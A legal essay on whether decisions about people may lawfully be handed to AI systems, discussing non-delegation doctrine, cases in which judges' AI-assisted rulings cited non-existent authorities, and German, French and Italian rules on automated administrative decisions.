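# Whether decisions about other people may be handed to AI systems: the legal principle of non-delegation and what it asks of deployers

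## What the principle says and the older law behind it

The principle of non-delegation holds that a person given a power to decide about others must exercise it personally. It belongs mainly to public law, which governs ministers, officials and tribunals, but it grew out of the law of agency, where a client who picks an agent for her skill expects her to do the work herself. *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* (Butler, 2025) gives three reasons for the principle in British law: Parliament chose who was to hold the function, the holder should stay answerable for it, and the public should be able to see where a decision came from.

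Lawyers developed the principle for human substitutes such as deputies, committees and contractors. Judges, benefits officials, insurers, employers and lawyers now pass some of the same work to AI systems. Those who do are deployers, meaning people or organisations that use an AI system in their own work, as opposed to the providers that built or sold it (the European Union's AI Act also uses the word "deployer"). The people affected, such as litigants, benefits claimants and job applicants, are third parties who did not choose the system and usually cannot refuse it.

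### The argument in steps

Applied to AI, the principle yields an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Someone with the authority to do so, such as a legislature or the parties to an arbitration, entrusted a function to a particular person.
2. The function affects third parties, who had no say in what tools that person would use.
3. Performing it takes judgment, and judgment requires a grasp of the reasons for and against each outcome in the case at hand.
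4. An AI system cannot answer for what it produces. Nobody can question it in Parliament, discipline it or sue it.
5. So a holder who lets a system do the judging, and who neither understands nor supervises that system, has not performed the function, even if the output happens to be right.

The conclusion counts only against a holder who neither understands nor supervises the system. It leaves open how to judge a holder who does one or both.

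The argument depends mostly on the claims about reasons and accountability. Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, finds both in public law, whose doctrines assume that clear reasons can be given for any use of public power and, by default, hold a human being legally responsible. Bateman argues that until automated systems meet those standards, lawyers should doubt that statutory powers can be automated. This is not a permanent ban, since some future system might meet them.

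Both claims also have fairly obvious replies. People sometimes decide well without being able to say why, so perhaps accuracy matters more than understanding the reasons. And a tool may not need to answer for itself if its user can answer for it. A surveyor, for example, answers for her measurements without knowing how to build the instrument.

The opening premise raises a different problem because it does not fit many private deployers. A minister gets her powers from Parliament and an arbitrator gets his from the parties, but an employer sifting job applications is mostly using its own freedom to contract, which nobody entrusted to it in the sense the argument requires. For many private deployers, the argument must therefore also rely on a statute, a professional duty or the law of negligence.

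### A delegate may not delegate

The principle is usually known by a Latin maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare*, which means that a delegate may not delegate. It restricts sub-delegation, the passing on of a power that someone else gave. Courts do not treat the maxim as absolute, despite its wording. Keyes notes in *From Delegatus to the Duty to Make Law* that lawyers have long regarded it as a presumption about how to read a statute. A court starts by assuming that the legislature meant the named person to decide, then looks for signs that it meant something else.

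The presumption covers only discretion and adjudication, not clerical work. Discretion means the power to choose between lawful outcomes by weighing the circumstances of the case. In Torkin Manes' *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, the lawyer Marco Falco applies this distinction to AI. He says an adjudicator may delegate research and administrative tasks, but not the decision or the reasons for it. Falco thinks even citations may arguably be delegated. That seems generous, given that in his main example, *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a Quebec court set aside an arbitrator's award because AI had drafted reasons that cited non-existent decisions.

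Applying a rule set by someone else does not count as sub-delegation either, even when it takes some judgment. Administrative Law Matters' *The Permissible Limits of Sub-Delegation* discusses two Canadian appeals from 2025. In one, the federal government had banned nine families of firearm and any "variants or modified versions", and the challengers objected that in practice a police registry settled which guns were variants. The Federal Court of Appeal rejected this, holding that the government had made the rule, that whether a given gun fell under it was a question of fact, and that the registry was only a guide that bound no judge or police officer. In the other, Quebec's labour commission could refuse a recruitment agency a licence over past offences that the commission considered connected with the agency's business. Quebec's Court of Appeal held that the word "connected" gave the commission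 enough direction.

The firearms ruling matters for AI because the judges looked at the registry's legal effect and gave little weight to how heavily the police relied on it. A deployer could describe almost any scoring system as a non-binding guide. It is harder to say whether that description should be enough when staff hardly ever depart from the guide.

A legislature can also displace the presumption outright. Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 permits the use of computers to make benefit decisions. The legal magazine Counsel points out that the section presumes humans are responsible for operating those computers, so a fully automated process with little oversight might still breach it. *Artificial Intelligence, Administrative Powers and Safeguards* (della Cananea, 2026) compares several legal systems and finds no fundamental objection to automated decisions in any of them;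 the German and Italian legislatures passed rules to settle that such decisions can be valid. Whether the law forbids a machine to decide therefore depends on the particular power and the words that grant it.

Even when the law permits delegation, the delegate needs criteria to work by. The leading illustration is *Morton v Canada* (2015), in which the Canadian fisheries minister had licensed a salmon-farming company to move young fish into the sea. The regulations allowed a transfer only if the fish carried no disease that might harm the fishery, but a condition in the licence let the company move diseased fish if its own veterinarian judged the risk to be low. The Federal Court accepted that the minister could delegate operational decisions of this sort, but it struck down the condition on two grounds. The condition conflicted with the regulations, and it was an improper delegation because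 the licence did not define "low risk" or specify to whom the risk applied, and the minister had kept no control over the veterinarian's choice. The company had to record each decision, but that did not solve the problem because the fish would already be in the sea by the time anyone read the record.

*Morton* is probably the most useful of the older authorities for AI. The judge accepted delegation, then asked what basis the delegate had for deciding and who could stop it. Deployers who rely on logs and audits to show control face the same timing problem.

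### Officials who act in a minister's name

The largest exception to the principle is the *Carltona* rule, which treats an official's decision as the minister's own. It comes from a wartime case in 1943, when the company Carltona Ltd challenged the requisition of a factory. A civil servant had made the order, but the regulations gave the power to the Commissioners of Works, whose head was a minister. The Court of Appeal rejected the challenge. Lord Greene said that ministers' functions were "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them". In theory the minister has delegated nothing, and answers for the result in Parliament.

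Later courts extended the rule to executive agencies, such as the one that ran England's motorways. They have also left ministers nearly free to choose which official decides, and Butler shows that a court will intervene only if the choice was irrational. But in *Bourgass*, the UK Supreme Court refused to let prison governors authorise long periods of segregation on the minister's behalf, because governors hold an independent office and the requirement of outside approval was there to protect the prisoner.

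An AI system fits this exception badly. The argument from workload does support applying the exception, since departments often buy these systems to handle their caseload. The argument from responsibility is harder to apply, because the minister answers for officials who have a rank and a superior and who can explain what they did. Butler finds serious doubt about whether the rule covers private contractors at all, and they build much of this software. Lord Sales, a senior British judge whose lectures Butler cites, has said that nobody can assume the approach to human delegates applies equally to an automated system.

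Parliament can also exclude the rule. The best-known example is the UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020). In 1973 a junior minister signed an order to detain the Irish republican Gerry Adams without trial. The legislation allowed such an order where "it appears to the Secretary of State" that a person was involved in terrorism, and there was no evidence that the Secretary of State, William Whitelaw, had considered the case. The court held the order invalid and quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape. Lord Kerr said that judges should look at the framework of the legislation, its language and the gravity of the consequences. In this case the court relied mainly on the language, which treated making an order and signing one separately and let junior ministers do only the signing.

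The scope of *Adams* is debatable. Administrative Law Matters' *Escape from Carltona?* (2020) reads it as consistent with the earlier cases. Benn's ministerial statement *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2025), however, called *Carltona* vital to government and announced clauses to reverse the ruling on custody orders retrospectively. Those clauses were still before Parliament in May 2026. Benn also said there could be no real doubt that Whitelaw would have made the same decision on the same material. He may well be right, but that made no difference under the law as the court stated it.

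### Acting under another's dictation

Someone who holds a power can fail to exercise it even without formally delegating it. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government*, which Butler discusses, the housing minister had a policy of refusing to allow mineral working on certain land if the Minister of Agriculture objected. He was entitled to have a policy and to ask a colleague's opinion, but this policy made the colleague's objection decisive and excluded all other considerations. The court held the refusal unlawful, even though the housing minister had formally delegated nothing and had issued the decision as his own. Lawyers call this acting under dictation.

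This is the rule most obviously relevant to AI recommendations, but it is weaker than it sounds. Butler's main criticism is that courts ask who made the final decision and pay little attention to what influenced it. In the *New College London* case, colleges vouched for foreign students, and immigration officers then decided whether to admit them. The Supreme Court found no delegation to the colleges, because officers made the final decision and did refuse a significant number of students whom a college had accepted. Courts have also been inconsistent about rigid policies. *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* notes that the orthodox rule requires officials to remain open to the particular case, yet some judges have let them apply a policy more or less automatically.

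### Two duties that share a name

The duty discussed so far is a duty to decide in person. The holder breaches it when someone or something else makes the decision, however good the result. Tort law has a different concept with a similar name, the non-delegable duty of care, and people discussing AI often confuse the two.

The modern authority is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). A ten-year-old girl suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson. The swimming teacher and the lifeguard worked for a contractor, and the council argued that it was not liable for any negligence on their part. The court held that it could be. Lord Sumption explained that a school may give the work to others, and usually does, but keeps the duty to see that they do it carefully.

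The same facts can therefore lead to different results under the two duties. Adams won without showing that anyone had been careless, or that a proper decision would have been in his favour. The girl in *Woodland* had to show negligence and injury, since being taught by a contractor did not in itself give her a claim. If the wrong person made a decision, a court usually sets it aside as ultra vires (outside the decision-maker's legal power), whereas the usual remedy for a breach of the duty of care is compensation.

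*Woodland* is also narrower than people sometimes suppose. Leaving aside cases about hazardous work and dangers on the highway, Lord Sumption listed five features:

- The claimant is a child, a patient or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent.
- An existing relationship puts the claimant in the defendant's custody or care.
- The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs its obligations.
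- The defendant has handed over a function that is an integral part of its duty, along with the control over the claimant that goes with it.
- The contractor was negligent in that very function.

He said he wanted "to prevent the exception from eating up the rule" that people are liable for their own fault. A hospital that lets software manage its inpatients' treatment might come within the list, but a bank that uses software to score loan applicants almost certainly would not, because the applicants are not in its care.

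### A housing officer and a risk score

To see how these rules interact, suppose a statute leaves it to a council's housing officer to decide which homeless applicants are "vulnerable" and so have priority for housing. The test comes from English law, under which applicants are vulnerable if homelessness would expose them to significantly more harm than others would face. *Clarke v RB Greenwich* (2026) quotes an earlier ruling that this is a matter of "evaluative judgment for the reviewer", who must pay close attention to all of the applicant's problems together.

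The council buys a system that reads each file and returns a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of serious harm. Under council guidance, applicants who score below 40 are not normally vulnerable. A man with depression and diabetes scores 31, though his doctor has written that he would deteriorate quickly on the street. The officer has two dozen files to finish that day and cannot see how the system calculated the score. She refuses the application and signs the letter.

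Producing the score is not clerical work, because it involves weighing the factors the statute requires her to weigh. No legislation authorises the system to do this, and *Carltona* doesn't cover it because the system is not an official. The threshold of 40 looks like the kind of criterion that was missing in *Morton*, but if she cannot say what a score of 31 measures, she is not much better off than the fisheries minister was with "low risk". If in practice she refuses everyone below 40, her position is close to that of the minister in *Lavender*. However, she signed the letter and could have departed from the score, which might satisfy a court that looks only at who made the final decision. The man probably has no claim under *Woodland*, because he was never in the council's care.

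English courts have already dealt with a version of her problem in which the adviser is a person, because councils often pay outside doctors to comment on applicants' medical evidence. In *Shala and Another v Birmingham City Council* (2007), the Court of Appeal warned councils not to appear to be using such advisers just to support a refusal. Garden Court Chambers' *Social Welfare Update* reports a later case, *Guiste v Lambeth* (2019), in which the reviewing officer seemed to have rejected the opinion of the applicant's psychiatrist. The court said that if she preferred the council's advisers, she had to explain why. An officer would find that hard to do if she had only the number 31 to weigh against a doctor's letter.

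What the officer should have done depends on which of four views one takes.

- **The person appointed must decide.** The officer has to reach her own judgment on each applicant, and a refusal that really rests on the score is unlawful even if the man was not vulnerable.
- **Supervised delegation is allowed.** She may let the system do part of the judging, provided that she understands what the score measures and is in a position to question and reverse it.
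- **Any tool will do, but its user answers for the output.** How she got to the refusal is her own affair, and she and the council must defend it, and pay for it if it was wrong, exactly as if no software had been involved.
- **The machine should decide where it decides better.** If the scores pick out vulnerable people more accurately and consistently than officers do, keeping the decision with her harms the applicants whom the statute is there to protect. Oxford Law Blogs (2017) published a cautious forerunner of this view, which treated machine learning as a machine like any other so long as responsible officials deploy it appropriately.

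## Judges and arbitrators: the person appointed must decide

The best case for the strictest of the four views comes from courts and arbitrations. Suppose a judge skipped a hearing and a cleverer colleague read the file and wrote the ruling for him. Few people would accept the ruling, even if it was correct, because the losing side had a right to the attention of the judge the law assigned to the case. Defenders of the strict view object to a ruling worked out by an AI system for the same reason.

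In September 2024, the Canadian Judicial Council, a body of senior judges, issued guidelines telling judges that they alone are responsible for their decisions. Under the guidelines, no judge may delegate the power to decide to an assistant or a computer program, whatever its capabilities.

### Five authorities that did not exist

The fullest judicial argument for the view is in the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), Falco's main example. Centre de Santé Osman, a care home for adults, signed agreements with a Montreal health authority in August 2019, but its first resident did not arrive until July 2022. Osman wanted an estimated $1,225,000 for the places left empty in between, and the authority refused in 2021. A national agreement allowed 90 days for a written notice of disagreement, but Osman's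 association, ARIHQ, did not send one until August 2024, nearly three years after the refusal.

The same agreement required the parties to choose an arbitrator from a list of ten. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard half a day of argument in July 2025 and ruled a month later that the claim was out of time. His own reasoning cited five authorities that did not exist: a 2016 article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award. Each of the three court references led to a real decision on an unrelated subject. Jeanniot had cited the arbitration award as an example of a time limit set by contract, but the nearest real match was a ruling about a 30-day limit in Quebec's Labour Code.

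Osman and ARIHQ asked the court to annul the award on two grounds. They argued first that a contract cannot change the legal time limit for suing, which is three years for a breach of contract. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument because Quebec courts may not review the merits of an arbitration award, so even a plain error of law would not have justified annulling it. He added that the Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar clause, which gave a building contractor 120 days to give notice of a claim. So Jeanniot could have found genuine case law for much the same conclusion, although another arbitrator had reached the opposite conclusion on the same question.

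They also argued that Jeanniot had handed part of the decision to AI. The health authority replied that the use of AI is not among the grounds for annulment in the Code of Civil Procedure. Sheehan agreed, but the Code does allow annulment when an arbitrator has departed from the agreed procedure, and he held that the parties were entitled to a decision by the arbitrator they had chosen. The authority also relied on rulings that had upheld immigration decisions made with a program called Chinook. Sheehan said those rulings did not help its case because an officer had made the decisions and the program only displayed the files.

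### Why the arbitrator had to do it himself

Sheehan gave four reasons for the ban on delegation: the parties' choice of arbitrator, the discipline of writing reasons, the secrecy of deliberation and public confidence.

One argument against letting arbitrators delegate their decisions rests on the parties' choice. Parties to an arbitration give up the ordinary courts and any appeal, and in return they choose who decides. They choose arbitrators for their knowledge and experience, so it would make little sense to let those arbitrators substitute someone else's judgment for their own.

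The argument from writing is that having to justify a decision helps people reach a good one. Sheehan quoted the Court of Appeal's remark that anyone who judges knows how often trying to justify a first impression shows that it was wrong. An arbitrator who starts from a fluent draft may never try. Sheehan also quoted the legal scholar Richard Re, who sees the issue as partly "whether the deciding court itself has adduced an acceptable justification". On Re's account, it is not enough that somebody else could have given a good justification.

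Quebec's Court of Appeal has held that arbitrators may not discuss a case with third parties once they begin deliberating, so that the award reflects their opinion alone. Sheehan thought that a decision-maker who types confidential material into an AI tool may breach this secrecy, because the tool may store the material and disclose it to other users. He also said that people might stop trusting the courts if they believed an opaque machine had made a decision.

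These reasons do not carry equal weight. The worry about stored material depends on the product, since a system that ran on the arbitrator's own computer and kept no data would not disclose any. Public confidence could change, since people might come to trust machine rulings if those proved reliable. The arguments from choice and from writing would apply to any system, however good. But litigants do not choose their judge, so for judges the argument from choice must rest instead on whom the law appointed.

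Sheehan would let arbitrators use researchers, clerks, translators, notes that the lawyers have prepared and help with citations, and consult colleagues, so long as nobody else takes over writing the reasons. He read the Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines as also banning judges from delegating the drafting of a decision to AI. But the passage he quoted forbids judges to delegate the power to decide and does not mention drafting. A judge can make up her mind and leave the first draft to someone else, as judges with clerks often do. The guidelines forbid that practice only if drafting is part of deciding, as the argument from writing holds.

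### What the false citations proved

The five authorities were the only ones Jeanniot had relied on in his own reasoning, and all five were invented. Sheehan inferred from this, on the balance of probabilities, that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result. The health authority objected that nobody had called an expert to show that AI was involved, but Sheehan did not think an expert was necessary.

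Invented citations are good evidence that a language model produced a passage and that nobody looked up its sources, but weaker evidence about who chose the outcome. The notice was nearly three years late under a 90-day clause, so Jeanniot could have concluded at the hearing that the claim must fail, then used a system only to find support. Sheehan did not distinguish this possibility from one in which the system chose the outcome. On his account he did not need to, because an arbitrator who delegates the reasons has already delegated too much. Someone who thinks deciding and writing are separable might conclude that the award was only badly researched.

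However, bad research alone would not have been enough to annul the award, because Sheehan had already held that an error of law is not a ground for annulment in Quebec. The result therefore depended on whether the decision had been delegated, and the only evidence of that was the errors.

He also limited the ruling, saying that an award is not set aside merely because it contains wrong references or because the arbitrator used AI as a drafting tool. Where the use was minimal, or concerned a less important issue, a court would weigh how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process and how far it affected the award. On an ordinary appeal, or where a court asks only whether a decision was reasonable, a sound decision might stand despite the same breach. In this case he thought the breach had probably affected the result, because a proper check of the authorities might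 have led Jeanniot to change his mind.

That last step does not fit the strict view well. If the wrong lies in letting something else decide, it should not matter whether a human would have decided differently, just as it did not matter in *Adams* what Whitelaw would have done. A defender of the strict view can reply that finding a breach and choosing a remedy are separate questions. Dubreuille (2026), in *No Delegation of Judgment*, reads the ruling more narrowly, as annulling an award only if its reasoning came from AI and the arbitrator had not effectively verified it. On that reading, an award would stand if the arbitrator had properly checked the AI's reasoning, which is the supervised delegation view. Sheehan's four reasons point towards the strict view and his limits point towards Dubreuille's, and the judgment doesn't settle which should prevail.

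The unofficial English version of the judgment, the Superior Court of Quebec's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), follows the French closely on the inference and its limits. However, it translates "hallucinées" as "fictitious", which loses the reference to AI. It also rewords passages that were originally in English, changing an Ontario judge's "outrageous" miscarriage of justice to an "egregious" one. The French judgment is the better source for quoting those passages.

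### When the drafter was a person

South African judges dealt with a similar complaint about a human drafter more than twenty years earlier. Milo, who was the drafter, describes the case in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (2026). In 1999 he was a trainee lawyer working for Peter Reynolds, who was arbitrating a commercial dispute. Reynolds told him what he thought of the case and how the award should go. Milo wrote a first draft, and Reynolds restructured it and made substantive changes. The losing company learned of this from Reynolds's itemised bill and went to court, alleging that Reynolds had delegated the decision to Milo.

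In *Total Support Management (Pty) Ltd and Another v Diversified Health Systems* (2002), the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa ruled against the company and found no misconduct by the arbitrator, Reynolds. The parties had agreed that he would have an assistant for substantive work, which could include writing a first draft under his direction. In the passage Milo quotes, the court said the question was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

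This is a better test than asking who typed the words. A judge who works out the result and the main reasons, has a system draft them and then reworks the draft is in much the same position as Reynolds, apart from the parties' consent. That is not true of a judge who uploads the file and asks the system who should win, even if she then looks up every citation. The two rulings could read exactly alike. In Reynolds's case there was a bill, and a court could have questioned the assistant. With AI, the nearest equivalent is the record of the judge's exchanges with the system, if anyone has kept it.

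An arbitrator's duty comes from the parties' agreement, so their consent matters. Milo argues that the parties may agree to give AI a larger part, as users of the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator do. People in court have usually made no such agreement.

### Johannesburg: suspicion without a finding

*FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in the High Court of South Africa, shows how hard it is to apply the test when the judge has said nothing about how he worked. A wealthy divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge (a lawyer sitting temporarily as a judge) ordered that the children stay at the private school. He later ordered that the first order take effect while the father tried to appeal, and the father challenged this second order before three judges.

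Shortly before the hearing, the father's lawyers gave the court a list of 11 discrepancies in the acting judge's citations. The other side accepted the list, and the senior librarian of the Johannesburg Society of Advocates confirmed it. (The table in the judgment has 12 entries, as Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* points out.) Several were mistakes a tired person could make, such as citing the right case with the wrong reference number. Others were harder to explain that way. Some quotations combined text from different cases, and one case the acting judge had cited in five paragraphs, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", did not exist. The mother's junior counsel had not supplied the false references, although the acting judge had attributed some of them to her.

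Two of the three judges upheld the order and saw no need to discuss AI. Justice Ingrid Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the *Lubbe* reference, yet she made no finding that the acting judge had used it. Nobody had heard his side, and she considered it improper to ask him in private.

Her main point rested on section 34 of South Africa's Constitution, which gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided in a fair public hearing before a court or another independent tribunal. She wrote that she would have held that the father's right had been infringed if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine". She made no such finding, so the remark does not bind later courts, but Webber Wentzel, the firm where Milo is a partner, expects it to carry weight.

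She then reconsidered the order herself on genuine authorities and reached the same result, against the father. Her review addressed his complaint that nobody had properly applied the law to his case. She said she would send her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which disciplines lawyers, so that it could investigate the acting judge. Litigants generally cannot sue a judge over a ruling, so discipline is the main sanction left.

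### A phrase left behind in Esquel

An Argentine court had more evidence of AI use. Perfil's *Sentence overturned because a judge used a ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the criminal appeal chamber in Esquel, in Chubut province, annulled the conviction of Raúl Payalef, whom Judge Carlos Richeri had sentenced to two and a half years in prison. Richeri had left a phrase in his ruling that revealed an AI assistant had helped draft it. The chamber ordered a new trial before a different judge.

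CIJur's catalogue entry for the decision of 15 October 2025, *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), lists human control, the giving of reasons and the "natural judge" among the issues. The natural judge is the judge designated in advance by law to try a case. Defendants do not choose their judge, but this principle requires the appointed person to decide their case, roughly as the parties' choice did in *ARIHQ*.

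Chubut's judges were allowed to use AI under certain conditions. Two months before the conviction, the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, had approved its *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025), which make a protocol compulsory. According to a later ruling on a further challenge in the same case, the Poder Judicial del Chubut's *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, the chamber started from the leftover phrase and then checked how far Richeri had complied with these directives. The chamber did not need a false citation to find fault with him, so the Esquel ruling supports the idea that delegation is itself a wrong better than *ARIHQ* does, though it does not support a ban on AI in judging.

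The natural judge principle does not require such a ban either. Giammalva Bonfigli's *Copiar y pegar* compares Esquel with a 2024 decision in which Colombia's Constitutional Court relied on the same principle and accepted judicial use of AI under certain conditions.

A second Colombian case is about prejudgment rather than delegation. El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* describes a trial for sexual offences in which, before the closing arguments, the defence found a draft conviction in the digital file, with an assessment of the evidence and an 18-year sentence. The draft showed signs of AI use, and the Supreme Court upheld the defendant's rights to due process and an impartial trial. A draft written by a clerk without AI at that stage would have been just as objectionable, because it would also have suggested that the court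 had made up its mind before the defence had finished.

### Whether the wrong is the delegation or the error

The Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026) is the clearest case for treating the error itself as the legal wrong. A company law tribunal in Mumbai had opened insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed a loan. It relied on six precedents, of which three did not exist and three contained invented passages. The bank said its lawyers had not cited them and the tribunal had found them through its own research. An appeal tribunal then repeated the references without noticing the errors. The Supreme Court set both decisions aside and sent the case back without deciding who should win.

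The Indian ruling sets a much harsher rule than Sheehan, which asked how much the false authorities had mattered. Under the Indian rule, a decision that relies on fabricated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not they affected the result, and even "an iota" of such material is enough. Opperman quoted the ruling at length but did not treat the acting judge's order as void, and counsel for both parents had agreed that it was not void.

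The Indian rule is harsh only towards fabricated material, and the judges said it does not affect the rightful use of AI. They did insist on human control at every stage of adjudication, and added in support of the strict view that people who habitually delegate their thinking may lose the ability to do it. But a machine-written ruling whose citations were all genuine would not break their rule.

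Such a ruling would probably escape detection everywhere else too. In Quebec and Johannesburg, suspicion arose only because the citations were false, and in Esquel only because of careless copying. A judge who delegated everything and then spent an hour checking references would have left neither sign. As AI systems fabricate fewer citations, even judges who check nothing will leave less evidence.

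This does not refute the strict view, because people can break a rule without anyone finding out. A juror who decides by tossing a coin does wrong even if she never tells anyone and the coin gives the right verdict. But the example gives the strict view only limited support, because the coin toss is wrong partly because it ignores the evidence, and an AI system that has read the file may take account of much of it. The strict view's objection to the machine-written ruling must therefore rest on the requirement that the appointed person do the weighing, which was the point of the example of the colleague down the corridor.

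I think that is right as far as it goes, but it leaves open what counts as doing the weighing.

A judge who checks only that the cases cited in a draft ruling exist and that the quotations match has avoided embarrassment but has not decided anything. If she reads the file, tests each step of the draft against it, considers what the losing side could still say and is ready to reverse the outcome, she has probably exercised her own judgment in the sense of *Total Support*, even if a system wrote most of the sentences. But she began from a conclusion she had not reached herself and may have found it harder to reject than she realised.

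False citations are a poor way to tell whether a judge has delegated a decision to an AI system. They can appear in a ruling when the judge decided the case himself and used the system only to supply citations, and a ruling can be free of them because the judge checked the citations, even though the system made the decision.

### Banning drafts or asking judges to disclose them

Courts have set different rules for their own judges' use of AI. The policy of India's Gujarat High Court bars AI drafting, while the English judiciary's statement of October 2026 permits AI assistance that the judge reviews. A judge always knows whether she is obeying the Gujarat rule, but it also prohibits what the second judge in the example above did, even though she has arguably done her job. The English approach would allow her draft, but it depends on a review that nobody outside her room can see.

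According to Webber Wentzel, outsiders would struggle to prove a breach in South Africa because judges' deliberations are confidential, no rule requires judges to disclose how they drafted a ruling, and courts presume that judges keep their oath unless there is cogent evidence otherwise. The position is often similar elsewhere. English guidance from October 2025 told judges that they generally need not describe their preparatory work, and New Zealand's guidance tells them they need not disclose using a chatbot.

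A duty to disclose would help more than a stricter ban. Non-binding guidelines that a Council of Europe body issued in December 2025 give parties a right to know which parts of a ruling generative AI assisted with. According to press reports cited by Webber Wentzel, a draft South African policy would make judges name the tool and describe any material contribution it made. An appeal court could then test the judge's account of how she used AI instead of inferring it from the footnotes. A judge might lie, but a false statement about how she reached a decision would be much clearer misconduct than a wrong citation. Reynolds's itemised bill similarly showed the losing company who had drafted the award, so the courts could ask whose judgment it reflected.

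## Public officials: discretion that a statute gives to a person

Not all the arguments for requiring a judge to decide in person apply to a tax office or a vehicle registry. Many of these offices' decisions follow directly from a rule and a few facts, and few people want an official to deliberate over each number plate. Legal systems have therefore mostly applied the duty to decide in person to only part of public administration, and they disagree about which part.

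### Germany: no full automation where there is a choice

Germany has the clearest rule. Section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act, as reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows a machine to issue a decision with no human involvement only if another legal provision permits automation and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

*Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion* (Covilla, 2024) illustrates the difference between those two terms with a bylaw that requires the local health authority to inspect fruit sellers. If the authority finds rotten fruit, it may close the shop, fine the owner or publicise the matter in the local newspaper. The authority exercises discretion when it chooses among these penalties. Deciding whether a bruised peach counts as "rotten" is a judgment about whether the rule applies, and German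 lawyers speak of a margin of assessment in the fairly few areas where courts leave such judgments to the authority.

The restriction covers only full automation, so officials may still use a program's recommendations. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer point out in *Germany* (2026) that authorities have made little use of section 35a, and the few practical examples are notices for the broadcasting fee and vehicle registration. The tax code has a looser test, which lets tax offices automate an assessment unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. Taxpayers can supply such a reason in a special section of the return.

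Discretion is an awkward test for whether a decision may be automated. Some decisions count as non-discretionary, and so may be automated, although no simple program could make them. For instance, a statute may require an authority to decide whether there is a "prevailing public interest". Because a court can review the authority's answer in full, the authority has no discretion in the technical sense. Other decisions are formally discretionary but leave the authority no choice in practice. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think automation may be lawful where the facts leave only one acceptable outcome, and they treat as borderline the cases where an authority has already bound itself by internal guidelines.

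### Choosing the rule once for everyone

The internal guidelines are the more serious difficulty. Suppose a law says that a student finance office "may" waive repayment of an overpaid grant where recovery would be unfair. Head office instructs its staff to waive repayment if the student earns less than €12,000 a year and the office caused the error. A program can apply that instruction without exercising discretion, but whoever wrote it exercised discretion in choosing €12,000 over €15,000 and in leaving out illness. That person decided for every future student without seeing their files. A student who earns €12,300 and is nursing a dying parent will have to repay because of a choice someone made before she applied.

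Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, argue that it is an illusion to think public law can limit automation to decisions that are beyond doubt. In most cases, they argue, programmers build both an interpretation of the law and some discretionary elements into the software. They consider it almost impossible to separate true discretion from the ordinary openness of legal language, and would rather ask whether a system helps the administration perform better. Covilla describes an Estonian draft law that would have allowed rule-based systems to make discretionary decisions, with internal guidelines listing the alternatives a system could consider.

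Galetta and Hofmann are right that a bound decision is often a discretionary one that somebody made earlier. That doesn't make the German line useless. Authorities wrote guidelines long before they had computers, and applying a published threshold treats people more equally than letting decisions depend on the moods of two dozen caseworkers. But an official can notice that a case does not fit the threshold, while the program in the example will apply it anyway unless someone has built in a way to make exceptions. In Germany, section 24 of the same Act partly addresses this problem by requiring an authority that automates to consider relevant facts that a person has supplied and the automated procedure would miss.

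It also matters who chose the figure. The student finance office, which the legislature named to make these decisions, has exercised its discretion, though only in general terms, if it debated €12,000 and adopted it, but not if a contractor's programmer entered the figure as a default and nobody at the office checked it. A bad rule in software also harms every case at once, as happened with Robodebt, an unlawful Australian scheme of automated welfare debts.

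### France and Italy: the authority must know its own rule

French senators used the non-delegation argument before the Constitutional Council to challenge a data protection bill that allowed authorities to make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. They said that an authority doing so would give up its power to assess individual situations. The Council rejected the argument in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018. It reasoned that the authority does not give up this power, because the algorithm applies rules and criteria that the authority has defined in advance. The Council thus accepted that an authority may exercise its judgment when it writes the rules.

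It approved the bill because of the safeguards that came with it. The authority must tell people that it used an algorithm and, if they ask, explain its main features. If the authority has to keep the algorithm's workings secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. People can ask the authority to reconsider, and it may not use an algorithm alone to answer them. The bill also ruled out full automation using sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

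The Council also required an authority to have enough command of the system, and of any changes to it, to explain to the person in detail and in an intelligible form how the system handled their case. The Council therefore held that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

The decision is not quite a ban on machine learning, though many people remember it as one. A language model usually stays fixed while an authority is using it, so it does not revise its rules in the sense the Council described. The requirement for an explanation is harder to meet. Nobody at the authority wrote down the criteria that a trained model applies, and if staff cannot explain why it refused one applicant and accepted another, the authority probably fails the French test even if the model has not changed since it was bought.

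Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, reached a similar position in a dispute over teaching posts. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign newly recruited teachers across the country, and some were sent far from home to posts they had not wanted, for no intelligible reason. In ruling 2270 of April 2019, the court welcomed automation for large, standardised procedures. But it treated the rule inside the software as an administrative rule made by people, one that citizens must be able to know and judges must be able to review in full. The court said officials cannot leave discretion to the software and must exercise it when they design the tool.

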